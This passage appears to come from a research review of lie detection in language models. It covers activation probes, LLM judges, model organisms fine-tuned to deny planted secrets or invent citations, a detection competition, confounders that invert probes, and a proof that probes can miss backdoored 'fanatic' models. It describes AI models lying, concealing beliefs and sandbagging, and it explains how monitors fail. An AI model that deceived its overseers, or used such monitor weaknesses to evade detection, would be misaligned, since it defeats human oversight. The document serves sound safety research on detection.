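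The judge was the most accurate detector on the trained organisms, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, compared with 0.95 and 0.97 for prompted lies on the two base models. But the test favoured the judge, which reads the chain of thought, because Cooney and colleagues kept only responses whose chain of thought revealed the hidden belief. The score of 0.82 is therefore weak evidence of how the judge would do on a model that lies without revealing its belief there.

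#### Whether fine-tuning caused the failures

The trained lies differed from the prompted ones in that they came from fine-tuning and were about the model's own secrets instead of trivia. To separate the effects of these two differences, the researchers gave an unmodified Qwen 3.5 27B the system prompt they had used to create the Gender Secret organisms. It then told the same kind of lie without fine-tuning.

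| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on instructed facts | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 | 0.65–0.70 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90–0.93 |
| Judge | 0.86–0.90 | 0.96 |

The first two detectors also failed on the prompted version, so fine-tuning can't be the main reason they failed on Gender Secret. They seem to be poor at detecting this kind of lie, whether the model is prompted or fine-tuned to tell it. Did-You-Lie worked well on the prompted version, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. Fine-tuning might have changed the signal the probe relies on, or the organism might no longer have represented its denial as a lie. The belief checks can't fully exclude the second possibility. Cooney and colleagues ran this comparison only for Gender Secret.

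#### More capable models

Detection of prompted lies improved with the capability of the model being monitored. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 open-weight models, from 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, on about 5,000 answers to trivia questions. They used 64 prompts that encouraged lying, by role-play, pressure or plain instruction, and 64 that encouraged honesty. For all four detectors, balanced accuracy rose with the model's score on a general capability index, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71.

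The trend had large exceptions. Kimi K2.6, the most capable model on the index, had a Did-You-Lie score of 0.73, below the median of 0.82. The judge's four lowest scores, from 0.52 to 0.60, were for Llama 3.3 70B and three older Gemma models, none of which writes out its reasoning before answering. Part of the judge's improvement may therefore come from having more text to read. The researchers didn't measure scaling on trained lies, where the two base models were the same size, so it is unknown whether the trend holds there.

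### The words of a denial

A model that knows an answer and a model that doesn't can both say "I do not know the answer," but only the first is lying. Al Zami and colleagues used such cases to test whether a detector responds to the lie or to its wording.

The researchers built two kinds of direction from activations, without labelled lies. For a *persona direction*, they had the model role-play several deceptive and several honest characters, then took the difference between the average activations for the two groups. One version used characters who deny knowledge they have. For a *knowledge direction*, they used 60 questions the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, about unrecorded details of real places. They wrote the same denial after every question before taking the difference between the two averages, so the wording of the reply couldn't affect the result.

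On Llama, most persona directions transferred well between the prompted datasets of Liars' Bench. The best combined version averaged 0.916, while ordinary probes trained on one dataset and tested on the others averaged 0.732. But on Qwen, the same method scored 0.453, below the ordinary probes' 0.559.

The results on the knowledge reports showed that some of this success depended on wording. On Llama, the version built from characters who deny their knowledge had a balanced accuracy of 0.910, but it was in effect detecting the words "I don't know". It flagged 88% of the lies and 95% of the honest denials, but none of the honest answers that claimed knowledge. Its balanced accuracy stayed high only because honest denials were rare, at 135 of 2,000 honest answers.

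Al Zami and colleagues then kept only lies and honest answers with the same wording. As a baseline they scored 1,000 random directions in each model. The last column gives the AUROC that only the top 2.5% of random directions exceeded:

| Model | Best persona direction | Knowledge direction | Top of the random range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.721 | 0.793 | 0.733 |
| Mistral Small | 0.784 | 0.840 | 0.755 |
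| Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.550 | 0.602 | 0.584 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.624 | 0.585 | 0.622 |

Random directions can score this well because the questions differ even though the replies are identical. If the lies follow questions about one topic and the honest denials follow questions about another, a direction that happens to separate the topics will also separate the labels. An AUROC of 0.72 is therefore much weaker evidence than usual. The knowledge direction beat the random range clearly on two models and narrowly on Qwen. Gemma's result comes from only 34 lies, and only the opening sentence of each reply was fixed.

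Gender Secret is a harder test because its lies come from a fine-tuned model. The knowledge direction, rebuilt inside the fine-tuned Llama, scored 0.861, just above the top of the random range (0.824). The score fell to 0.629 when the researchers fed the same transcripts to the unmodified Llama, so most of the signal came from the fine-tuned model's internal state rather than the text. On the fine-tuned Mistral, the direction scored 0.440, but we can't tell whether the method failed or the model didn't hold the belief.

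Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors at a strict threshold that allowed false alarms on 1% of honest answers. None of them caught even half of the lies on any model. Poor calibration wasn't the explanation, because they set the threshold for each dataset using its own honest answers.

### A competition between detectors

Liars' Bench was public, so developers could adjust a detector until it worked on the benchmark. In July 2026, Cadenza Labs and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which gives researchers remote access to the internals of large models, ran *Aletheia's Quest*, a competition with hidden test data and $50,000 in prizes. Cadenza Labs had invited other researchers to build the datasets of lies through a separate call, *Red Team*.

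The competition used models from the Qwen, Gemma and Nemotron families, with 27 to 120 billion parameters. Some had extra fine-tuning that made them lie. In the black-box track, a detector could read the conversation, question the suspect model and use a smaller trusted model as a judge. In the white-box track, it could also read activations.

Nineteen teams competed, including one from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group that later published the scores on two validation datasets, Iris and Notus. These are average AUROCs over the three model families:

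| Detector | Iris | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers' judge | 0.961 | 0.556 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.587 | 0.548 |
| Mean Probe | 0.746 | 0.543 |
| Follow-Up Probe | 0.740 | 0.523 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.561 | 0.569 |
| EleutherAI, black-box | 0.966 | 0.885 |
| EleutherAI, white-box | 0.987 | 0.903 |

Scores differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. The Follow-Up Probe scored 0.989 on Iris with Qwen but 0.479 with Nemotron, so testing it on Qwen alone would have made the problem look nearly solved.

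EleutherAI's best method works much like fact-checking. The judge first answers the user's question without seeing the suspect model's reply. It then rewrites the reply as a list of claims, removing the persona and padding, and decides whether the reply is honest or deceptive. It decides twice, with the options in a different order each time, to cancel any preference for the first option. For the white-box version, the team added the suspect model's own verdict on its transcript, and used an activation probe only when the transcript involved tools and contained no claims to check.

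This works well on lies such as the claim that Fiji is a brand of bottled water, and most of the examples the organisers released for development were similar. It should also catch honest mistakes, as long as the judge can produce the correct answer. That helps with detecting misleading outputs, but the judge had only 9 billion parameters, so on a hard programming problem it would often make the same mistake as the model it was checking or fail to find the answer.

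EleutherAI also found that a judge can catch some lies that seem undetectable from the text. The team took 60 questions that Gemma always answered correctly and 60 that it always got wrong, and paired every question with the same reply, which said that the model didn't know the answer. Three judges separated the two groups with AUROCs of 0.66 to 0.76. Whether the small judge could answer a question correctly was an even better predictor of which group the question belonged to, with an AUROC of about 0.82. Models learn from much of the same text, so they tend to be able to answer the same questions. A high score for an activation detector on identical denials therefore needs to be compared with this baseline before it is attributed to information in the activations.

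On the last day of the competition, the team SAIN passed EleutherAI on both validation leaderboards, scoring about 0.97 in the white-box track and 0.95 in the black-box track. The final ranking used ten hidden datasets. Al Zami and colleagues report that the white-box winner had the suspect model judge its own transcript. EleutherAI had found that this method worked very well for Qwen 3.5 27B, as long as the model treated the transcript as someone else's, but less well for Gemma and Nemotron.

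Al Zami and colleagues scored their own detectors on the eight hidden datasets they could access, using a procedure fixed in advance, and compared the results with 30 published entries on the same datasets. On these new organisms, their main detector, which adds a persona direction and the knowledge direction, averaged 0.657 and would have come 16th. A simpler, conventional probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions averaged 0.784 and would have come fifth. Including the reasoning tokens raised the main detector's average to 0.758, which suggests that some lies were easier to detect in the reasoning than in the answer.

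Both accounts of the competition describe reversed rankings. The main detector of Al Zami and colleagues scored 0.189 on one organism, and all five probes that EleutherAI later tested on a wider collection scored significantly below chance on at least one dataset. Correcting the sign would again require labelled examples of the new kind of lie.

### Models that believe what they were trained to say

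A detector that looks for a conflict between what a model says and what it believes should miss a model that sincerely holds a harmful belief. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (Haralambiev, 2026) claims to prove that no efficient probe can detect certain models of this kind.

The proof relies on the cryptographic assumption that pseudorandom functions exist. The outputs of these functions look random to anyone who lacks the secret key and has only a realistic amount of computation. In the proof, such a function determines which inputs trigger the harmful behaviour. Anyone who could predict the triggers better than chance could tell the function from a truly random one, which contradicts the assumption.

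This establishes that the triggers are hard to predict from the *inputs*. Extending the result to activations requires assuming that someone without the key could compute those activations. But a model that acts on its trigger must have the key in its weights and must compute whether the trigger is present before it acts. A probe could in principle read that result. The proof also doesn't depend on the model being sincere, so it would apply to a conscious liar with an equally complicated trigger.

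Haralambiev hypothesises that training a model to justify its behaviour could push it towards such complexity. In his experiment, two models learned the same harmful behaviour, and one also learned to justify it as good for the user. Probes flagged the model without this extra training far more often. However, the trigger was a single topic, which is far from pseudorandom. One of the probes also flagged the original, harmless model in 33% to 83% of cases, depending on the layers it used. The experiment is consistent with the simpler claim that justifications can change a probe's scores, but it doesn't confirm the theorem.

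Outputs can mislead without cryptography. A model that writes a faulty function for finding the second-largest value may be as sincere as a fanatic, but unlike the fanatic's belief, the function is only a mistake that a test would expose.

### How close these organisms are to preference-trained models

In both model organisms and preference-trained models, the bad outputs come from training, so a detector can't rely on an instruction in the prompt. The decline of Did-You-Lie on the organisms suggests that fine-tuning can weaken a probe even when researchers rebuild it for the new model. Preference training may therefore weaken probes too.

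But the organisms were trained very differently from preference-trained models. Cooney and colleagues trained theirs to copy answers that a prompt had elicited, and they acknowledge that the result may still resemble prompted behaviour. A preference-trained model learns from a reward, without answers to copy. Nobody tells it what to conceal, and it may have nothing to conceal. Each organism also has a single planted secret, while a preference-trained model can make errors about any fact or in any line of code.

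The questions differ as well. Hallucinates Citations is the organism most like the models of Wen and colleagues, which invented quotations to support their answers. But the detectors in this test scored its reply when asked whether it invents citations deliberately, which it had learned to deny, rather than the invented citations themselves. A detector could catch every such denial and still miss a false citation in an ordinary answer. A preference-trained model might also truthfully say that it never deliberately invents sources, because it doesn't represent its quotations as inventions.

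## Controlled tests of what a probe responds to

Several probes in these studies scored far below 0.5 on a new dataset, possibly because a confounder that accompanied lies in the training dataset accompanied honest answers in the new one. Researchers can test this explanation by building datasets in which truth conflicts with a suspected confounder.

### How a confounder reverses a probe

Suppose that a model's activation depends on two properties of an answer. Let $t$ be +1 if the answer is true and −1 if it is false. Let $c$ be +1 if the answer complies with the instructions and −1 if it doesn't. The activation is

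$$a = t\,u + 2c\,v,$$

where $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular directions of length 1, so compliance has twice the effect of truth.

A builder subtracts the average activation of false answers from that of true ones. If every true answer in the training data complies and every false one doesn't, the averages are $u + 2v$ and $-u - 2v$. The direction and score are then

$$w = 2u + 4v, \qquad s = w \cdot a = 2t + 8c.$$

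On new examples of the same kind, $c = t$ and the score is $10t$, so the probe looks perfect, with an AUROC of 1. But if the true answers break the instructions and the false ones follow them, $c = -t$ and the score is $-6t$. Every false answer then scores higher than every true one, and the AUROC falls to 0, although the activations contain the truth as clearly as before.

If $t$ and $c$ are independent in training, compliance averages out. The direction is $2u$, the score is $2t$, and the probe works whether or not an answer complies. (The truth probes that failed on negated statements lacked this kind of balance.)

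Partial agreement can also reverse the ranking. If $t$ and $c$ agree in a fraction $p$ of balanced training examples, the score is $2t + 8(2p-1)c$. When $c = -t$, this score reverses the ranking for any $p$ above 62.5%. A test set where truth and compliance are unrelated could hide the problem, because a probe trained with perfect agreement would still get a respectable AUROC of 0.75.

Most published probes use logistic regression, but it finds the same direction in this example when the confounder and the label agree perfectly. *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes* (Holstege, Wouters and colleagues, 2026) explains why regression also favours properties with large effects on the activations. The usual penalty applies to squared weights, and a property that moves the activations twice as far needs only half the weight to change the score by the same amount.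 Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. In a simulation where the confounder agreed with the label 90% of the time, whitening gave nearly perfect accuracy as long as there were fewer noise dimensions than training examples. It can't help if the confounder and the label always agree, because the data then contain nothing that separates them.

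### The same reversal in a reward-trained model

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, produced almost exactly this reversal in a language model. In a simple game, the system prompt stated a secret bit (0 or 1), and a user claiming to be an ally or a rival asked for it. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. The model answered with one of two letters, whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so a probe couldn't succeed by recognising a particular letter.

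After training, Gemma 2 9B gave every rival a false answer. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 for detecting the true bit in conversations with rivals. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations.

With allies, the true bit is always the bit that the game requires the model to report, so the first probe could be detecting either. With rivals, the two bits are opposites, so the AUROC for one is 1 minus the AUROC for the other, and a score of 0.006 for the true bit is the same result as 0.994 for the required bit. Someone who saw only the 0.006 might wrongly conclude that reward training had removed the truth from the activations.

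The second probe also had the advantage of training on about twice as many examples, including labelled deceptive ones. Because the prompt stated the bit, the probe may have detected a copy of the prompt rather than anything resembling a belief. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two quantities. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation could still recover the bit from the later layers of an instructed Gemma model, but that model deceived rivals only some of the time. All three attempts to teach the harder game with reinforcement learning failed.

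Training a probe only on conversations with allies doesn't always cause a reversal with rivals, so the training labels alone don't determine the outcome. One Llama model and one Mistral model learned to give every rival the same bit, regardless of the truth. Probes trained on these models' conversations with allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 on their conversations with rivals.

#### When the probe changes instead of the model

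Jayabahu also found a problem with training a new probe for every condition. The experiment used 14 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals, all with the same Llama 3.1 8B model. Probes trained separately for each version had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000, while a single probe trained on a fifteenth version and left unchanged scored from 0.875 to 1.000. For one instruction, the separately trained probe scored 0.080 and the unchanged one 0.986 on the same trials, although both were perfect on conversations with allies.

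This complicates comparisons between models before and after fine-tuning. Cooney and colleagues trained a new Did-You-Lie probe for each model organism, so part of the probe's decline in performance could come from differences between the probes. But keeping the same probe isn't always better. When Jayabahu moved one from the simple game to the harder one, it scored 0.282 on a model for which a new probe scored 1.000. Reporting results from both the reused and new probes makes it easier to see whether the model or the probe has changed.

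### Fifteen characters with false beliefs

Von Klinski and colleagues looked for confounders in eight published probes. They had Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B play 15 characters whose beliefs contradict established facts. Five characters are present-day (such as a flat-earther), five are fictional (such as a wizard from Harry Potter), and five are historical (such as a medieval physician). Each model answered 1,486 questions both in character and as an ordinary assistant, which gave 8,916 responses in total. The researchers kept only questions that the assistant answered correctly in repeated samples, and one researcher checked the answers by hand.

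They define a lie as a statement that contradicts what the model believes as the default assistant, even if the character it is playing would believe the statement. This definition suits the detection of misleading outputs, because the user receives the same false information whether or not the character believes it. It is more debatable as a definition of lying, since a flat-earther who says the Earth is flat is sincere.

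In the first test, each answer followed the prompt that had produced it, so a probe could succeed just by recognising the character's prompt. The shared-persona test removes this clue by placing both answers after the same character prompt. For example, both versions tell the model that it is a conspiracy theorist and ask whether the 1969 Moon landing was staged. One version then gives the character's answer that it was, and the other gives the assistant's answer that it wasn't.

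Three more tests each give the false answer a different advantage:

| Test | Advantage of the false answer | True answer | False answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | It is more probable, after 16 rounds of a quiz that awards points only for false answers | 11 is prime | 11 is not prime |
| Persona belief | It matches the private belief of a character, Nora, but the prompt lets the model disagree with her | 7 × 6 is 42 | 7 × 6 is 13 |
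| Compliance | It follows an instruction to use square brackets | (13) for 7 + 6 | [11] for 7 + 6 |

Some examples in the compliance test require round brackets instead, so the shape of the brackets doesn't reveal the label. These are the AUROCs for five probes on Llama, with the first two columns averaged over the characters:

| Probe | Original prompts | Shared persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
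|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did-You-Lie | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Instructed facts, logistic regression | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| True and false statements, chat version | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| DolusChat | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| New probe | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

When both answers followed the character's prompt, Did-You-Lie's ranking went from good to inverted. The model hadn't written the truthful answers under that prompt, and this mismatch alone might have caused the inversion. To check, the researchers placed both answers after the ordinary assistant prompt. Did-You-Lie then scored 0.991, even though the character's answers were now the mismatched ones.

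On the compliance test, every earlier probe scored below 0.4 except one, whose sign was reversed in most of the tests. This is strong evidence that these probes respond to something that normally accompanies obedience. They may also respond to probability, because an answer in the wrong brackets is presumably improbable as well as disobedient. But Did-You-Lie and the chat version of the truth probe both passed the likelihood test perfectly, so low probability probably doesn't fully explain their results.

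Compliance doesn't fully explain the shared-persona results. DolusChat had the lowest compliance score but still did better than any other earlier probe with a shared persona. The character prompts describe who the model should be but don't order it to state falsehoods, so a true answer may violate such a prompt much less clearly than round brackets violate an instruction to use square ones.

### Training on answers that disobey

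Von Klinski and colleagues made the new probe by extending the chat version of the truth probe with the questions described earlier, in which a model can obey only by giving a false answer. The models assigned over 99% of the probability to the obedient answer, so the true answer is both disobedient and unlikely in these examples.

The added questions make up a third of the training data. In the rest, the user asks the model to state a fact, so a true statement complies and a false one doesn't. If compliance had twice the effect of truth, as in the worked example, this mixture wouldn't fix a difference-of-means probe, because truth and compliance agree in about 67% of examples and the ranking would invert above 62.5%. Logistic regression can do better because its fitting penalizes errors on individual examples. It can classify both the compliant and the noncompliant examples correctly only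 if truth contributes more to the score than compliance does. So the fix may depend on the fitting method as well as on the new examples.

The researchers also rebuilt the probe one change at a time. On Llama, most of the improvement with a shared persona came from reading the marker that ends the answer instead of the last token of the statement, which raised the truth probe's score from 0.607 to 0.898. Switching to the chat format left the score about the same, at 0.885, and adding the conflicting questions raised it to 0.975. The conflicting questions had a much larger effect on the compliance test, where they raised the score from 0.105 to 1.000. They may also have mattered more on Gemma 4, where the chat version of the truth probe scored 0.215 with a shared persona and the new probe scored 0.988.

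The new probe's perfect scores on the three confounder tests are limited evidence, because the researchers chose those confounders and designed the training data to remove them. The persona results are better evidence because the training data contained no characters. The probe's average score across the characters was at least 0.900 on every model, and its lowest single score was 0.693, for the wizard on Gemma 3.

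Results on the three tests didn't always predict results elsewhere. On Gemma 4, Did-You-Lie scored at least 0.990 on each test but only 0.171 with a shared persona. Von Klinski and colleagues conclude that there may be another confounder. The follow-up question could be part of the problem, because the model may judge the earlier answer as the character would, and a flat-earther who calls the Earth round is lying by the character's own beliefs. Conversely, the probe trained on whether the model is a helpful AI scored only 0.257 for likelihood and 0.001 for persona belief on Gemma 4, but 0.916 with a shared persona.

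### Right answers that the model rejects

Models usually endorse their right answers more often than their wrong ones, so a probe trained to detect correctness may learn to detect endorsement instead. Lu (2026) separated the two in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*. Four models, with up to 14 billion parameters, each gave eight answers to every question. Lu kept one right and one wrong answer per question where possible, then asked the model whether it believed each was correct. The critical cases were right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed.

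If $c$ in the worked example stands for endorsement, the probe trained with perfect agreement gives the rejected right answers a score of −6 and the endorsed wrong answers a score of 6. Lu trained real probes on right and wrong answers, without using the model's opinions, and transferred them between mathematics problems and questions about film actors. In all eight comparisons, these probes also tended to rank the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones.

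If the model overlooked the problem with repeated numbers, the second-largest function is probably a wrong answer that the model endorses. A correctness probe of this kind could then rate it above a correct function that the model doubts. Lu selected cases where the model's opinion strongly conflicted with correctness, so the experiment doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary use.

When Lu separated the labels and estimated one direction for endorsement and another for correctness, the endorsement direction transferred in every comparison, but the correctness direction always scored below chance. Unlike the model in the persona experiments, which had demonstrably learned the right answers, a model that confidently endorses a wrong answer may have no other representation of the truth for the probe to find. The labels may also have been incompletely separated, because confidence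 comes in degrees and Lu's labels recorded only yes or no.

### Choosing which directions to keep

When examples that separate truth from a confounder are hard to collect, a developer could try removing the confounder's directions from the activations. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* explores this approach with probes trained on role-plays in which Llama 3.1 8B has a chance to lie. The researchers averaged the activations over each response and computed the top 100 principal components of these averages.

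They first tested whether any subset of components would transfer. A search started with no components and repeatedly added the one that most improved the AUROC on labelled examples from the new dataset. The probe's weights still came from the role-plays. The search stopped after an average of 8 to 15 components, depending on the dataset. They then scored the selected subset on examples the search hadn't used.

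The second method needed no labels from the new dataset. GPT-5 mini read the role-play examples with the highest and lowest values on each component, described the difference, and rated from 1 to 10 how useful the component might be for detecting deception elsewhere. The researchers ran the ratings twice and kept the 19 components that received a 6, the highest rating given, both times.

| New dataset | Full activations | 19 components chosen by the judge | Components chosen with new labels | Probe trained on the new dataset |
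|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading report | 0.706 | 0.881 | 0.929 | 0.936 |
| Sandbagging | 0.606 | 0.662 | 0.832 | 0.869 |

The last two columns show that the role-plays contained much of the information needed for transfer, but a developer without labels wouldn't have those results. Such a developer could use the judge's choice, which recovered 78% of the possible gain on the trading report but only 25% on sandbagging. A third test, the trading follow-up, left little room for improvement because the ordinary probe already scored 0.874.

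The ordinary probe relied mostly on high-variance components, such as the 7th and 8th, while the search chose many with much lower variance, including the 89th and 93rd for the trading report. This fits Holstege and colleagues' explanation of why probes favour large effects. One component that the search chose for two of the datasets seemed to the judge to separate talk of medical leave from talk of projects, and it received a rating of only 3. So a component's description can be a poor guide to whether the component transfers.

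These results come from one model and one training dataset, and the trading report test has only 61 deceptive responses. The method also can't repair perfectly confounded data. In the worked example with perfect agreement, the activations vary only along $u + 2v$, a single principal component, so the method can't remove the confounder without also removing the information about truth.

### A bound on transfer

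Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, give a general limit on how badly a classifier can do on new data:

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T) + \lambda.$$

Here $h$ is a detector with a fixed threshold, $S$ is the kind of data it was trained on, and $T$ is the new kind. The left side is the share of new outputs that $h$ misclassifies. In practice there is also a term for sampling error, which shrinks as the samples grow.

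The probe from the worked example can illustrate each term. It was trained on answers for which truth and compliance agree, and it classifies an answer as true if the score is above zero. In the new answers, truth and compliance conflict.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $\varepsilon_S(h)$ | The detector's error rate on data like its training data | 0 |
| $\tfrac{1}{2}d(S,T)$ | The largest change, from one dataset to the other, in how often two classifiers of the same type disagree | 1 |
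| $\lambda$ | The lowest combined error rate, added over both datasets, that any one classifier of that type can achieve | 0 |

Comparing a linear classifier that uses only truth with one that uses only compliance gives the distance. The two agree on every training answer and disagree on every new one, so their rate of disagreement rises from 0 to 1. The last term is 0 because the truth classifier makes no mistakes on either dataset. The bound is therefore 1, which is also the detector's actual error rate.

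But the truth classifier also has a bound of 1, and it makes no errors. An upper bound limits the error without predicting it. A large distance can explain why a good result on the training data didn't guarantee a good result on other data, but it doesn't prove that a detector will fail.

For most of the transfers in these studies, the bound would be too loose to be useful. Developers can estimate the distance without labels by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. If a linear classifier can do this perfectly, half the distance is at least 1, so the bound allows any error rate. Trivia answers and Python programs are surely that easy to distinguish, and so are plain facts and trading reports. Yet Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe, trained on plain facts, ranked deceptive trading reports almost perfectly.

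The last term is more informative about preference-trained models, but it is harder to measure. If a model doesn't represent its bugs, even the best linear probe does no better than chance at identifying which programs are wrong. With equal numbers of right and wrong programs, $\lambda$ is then at least about 0.5, and training the probe on different data won't lower its error on those programs.

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, proved that without labelled examples from the new data, no learning method is guaranteed to transfer when only the distance or only $\lambda$ is small. In one of their examples, training points and new points alternate along a line, so the distance between the two datasets is tiny. But every training point has one label and every new point has the other, so $\lambda$ is close to 1 and a classifier that is perfect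 on the training points gets nearly every new point wrong. Unlabelled programs could therefore look very similar to a detector's training data and still have the opposite labels, which a developer could discover only by checking whether some of the programs are correct.
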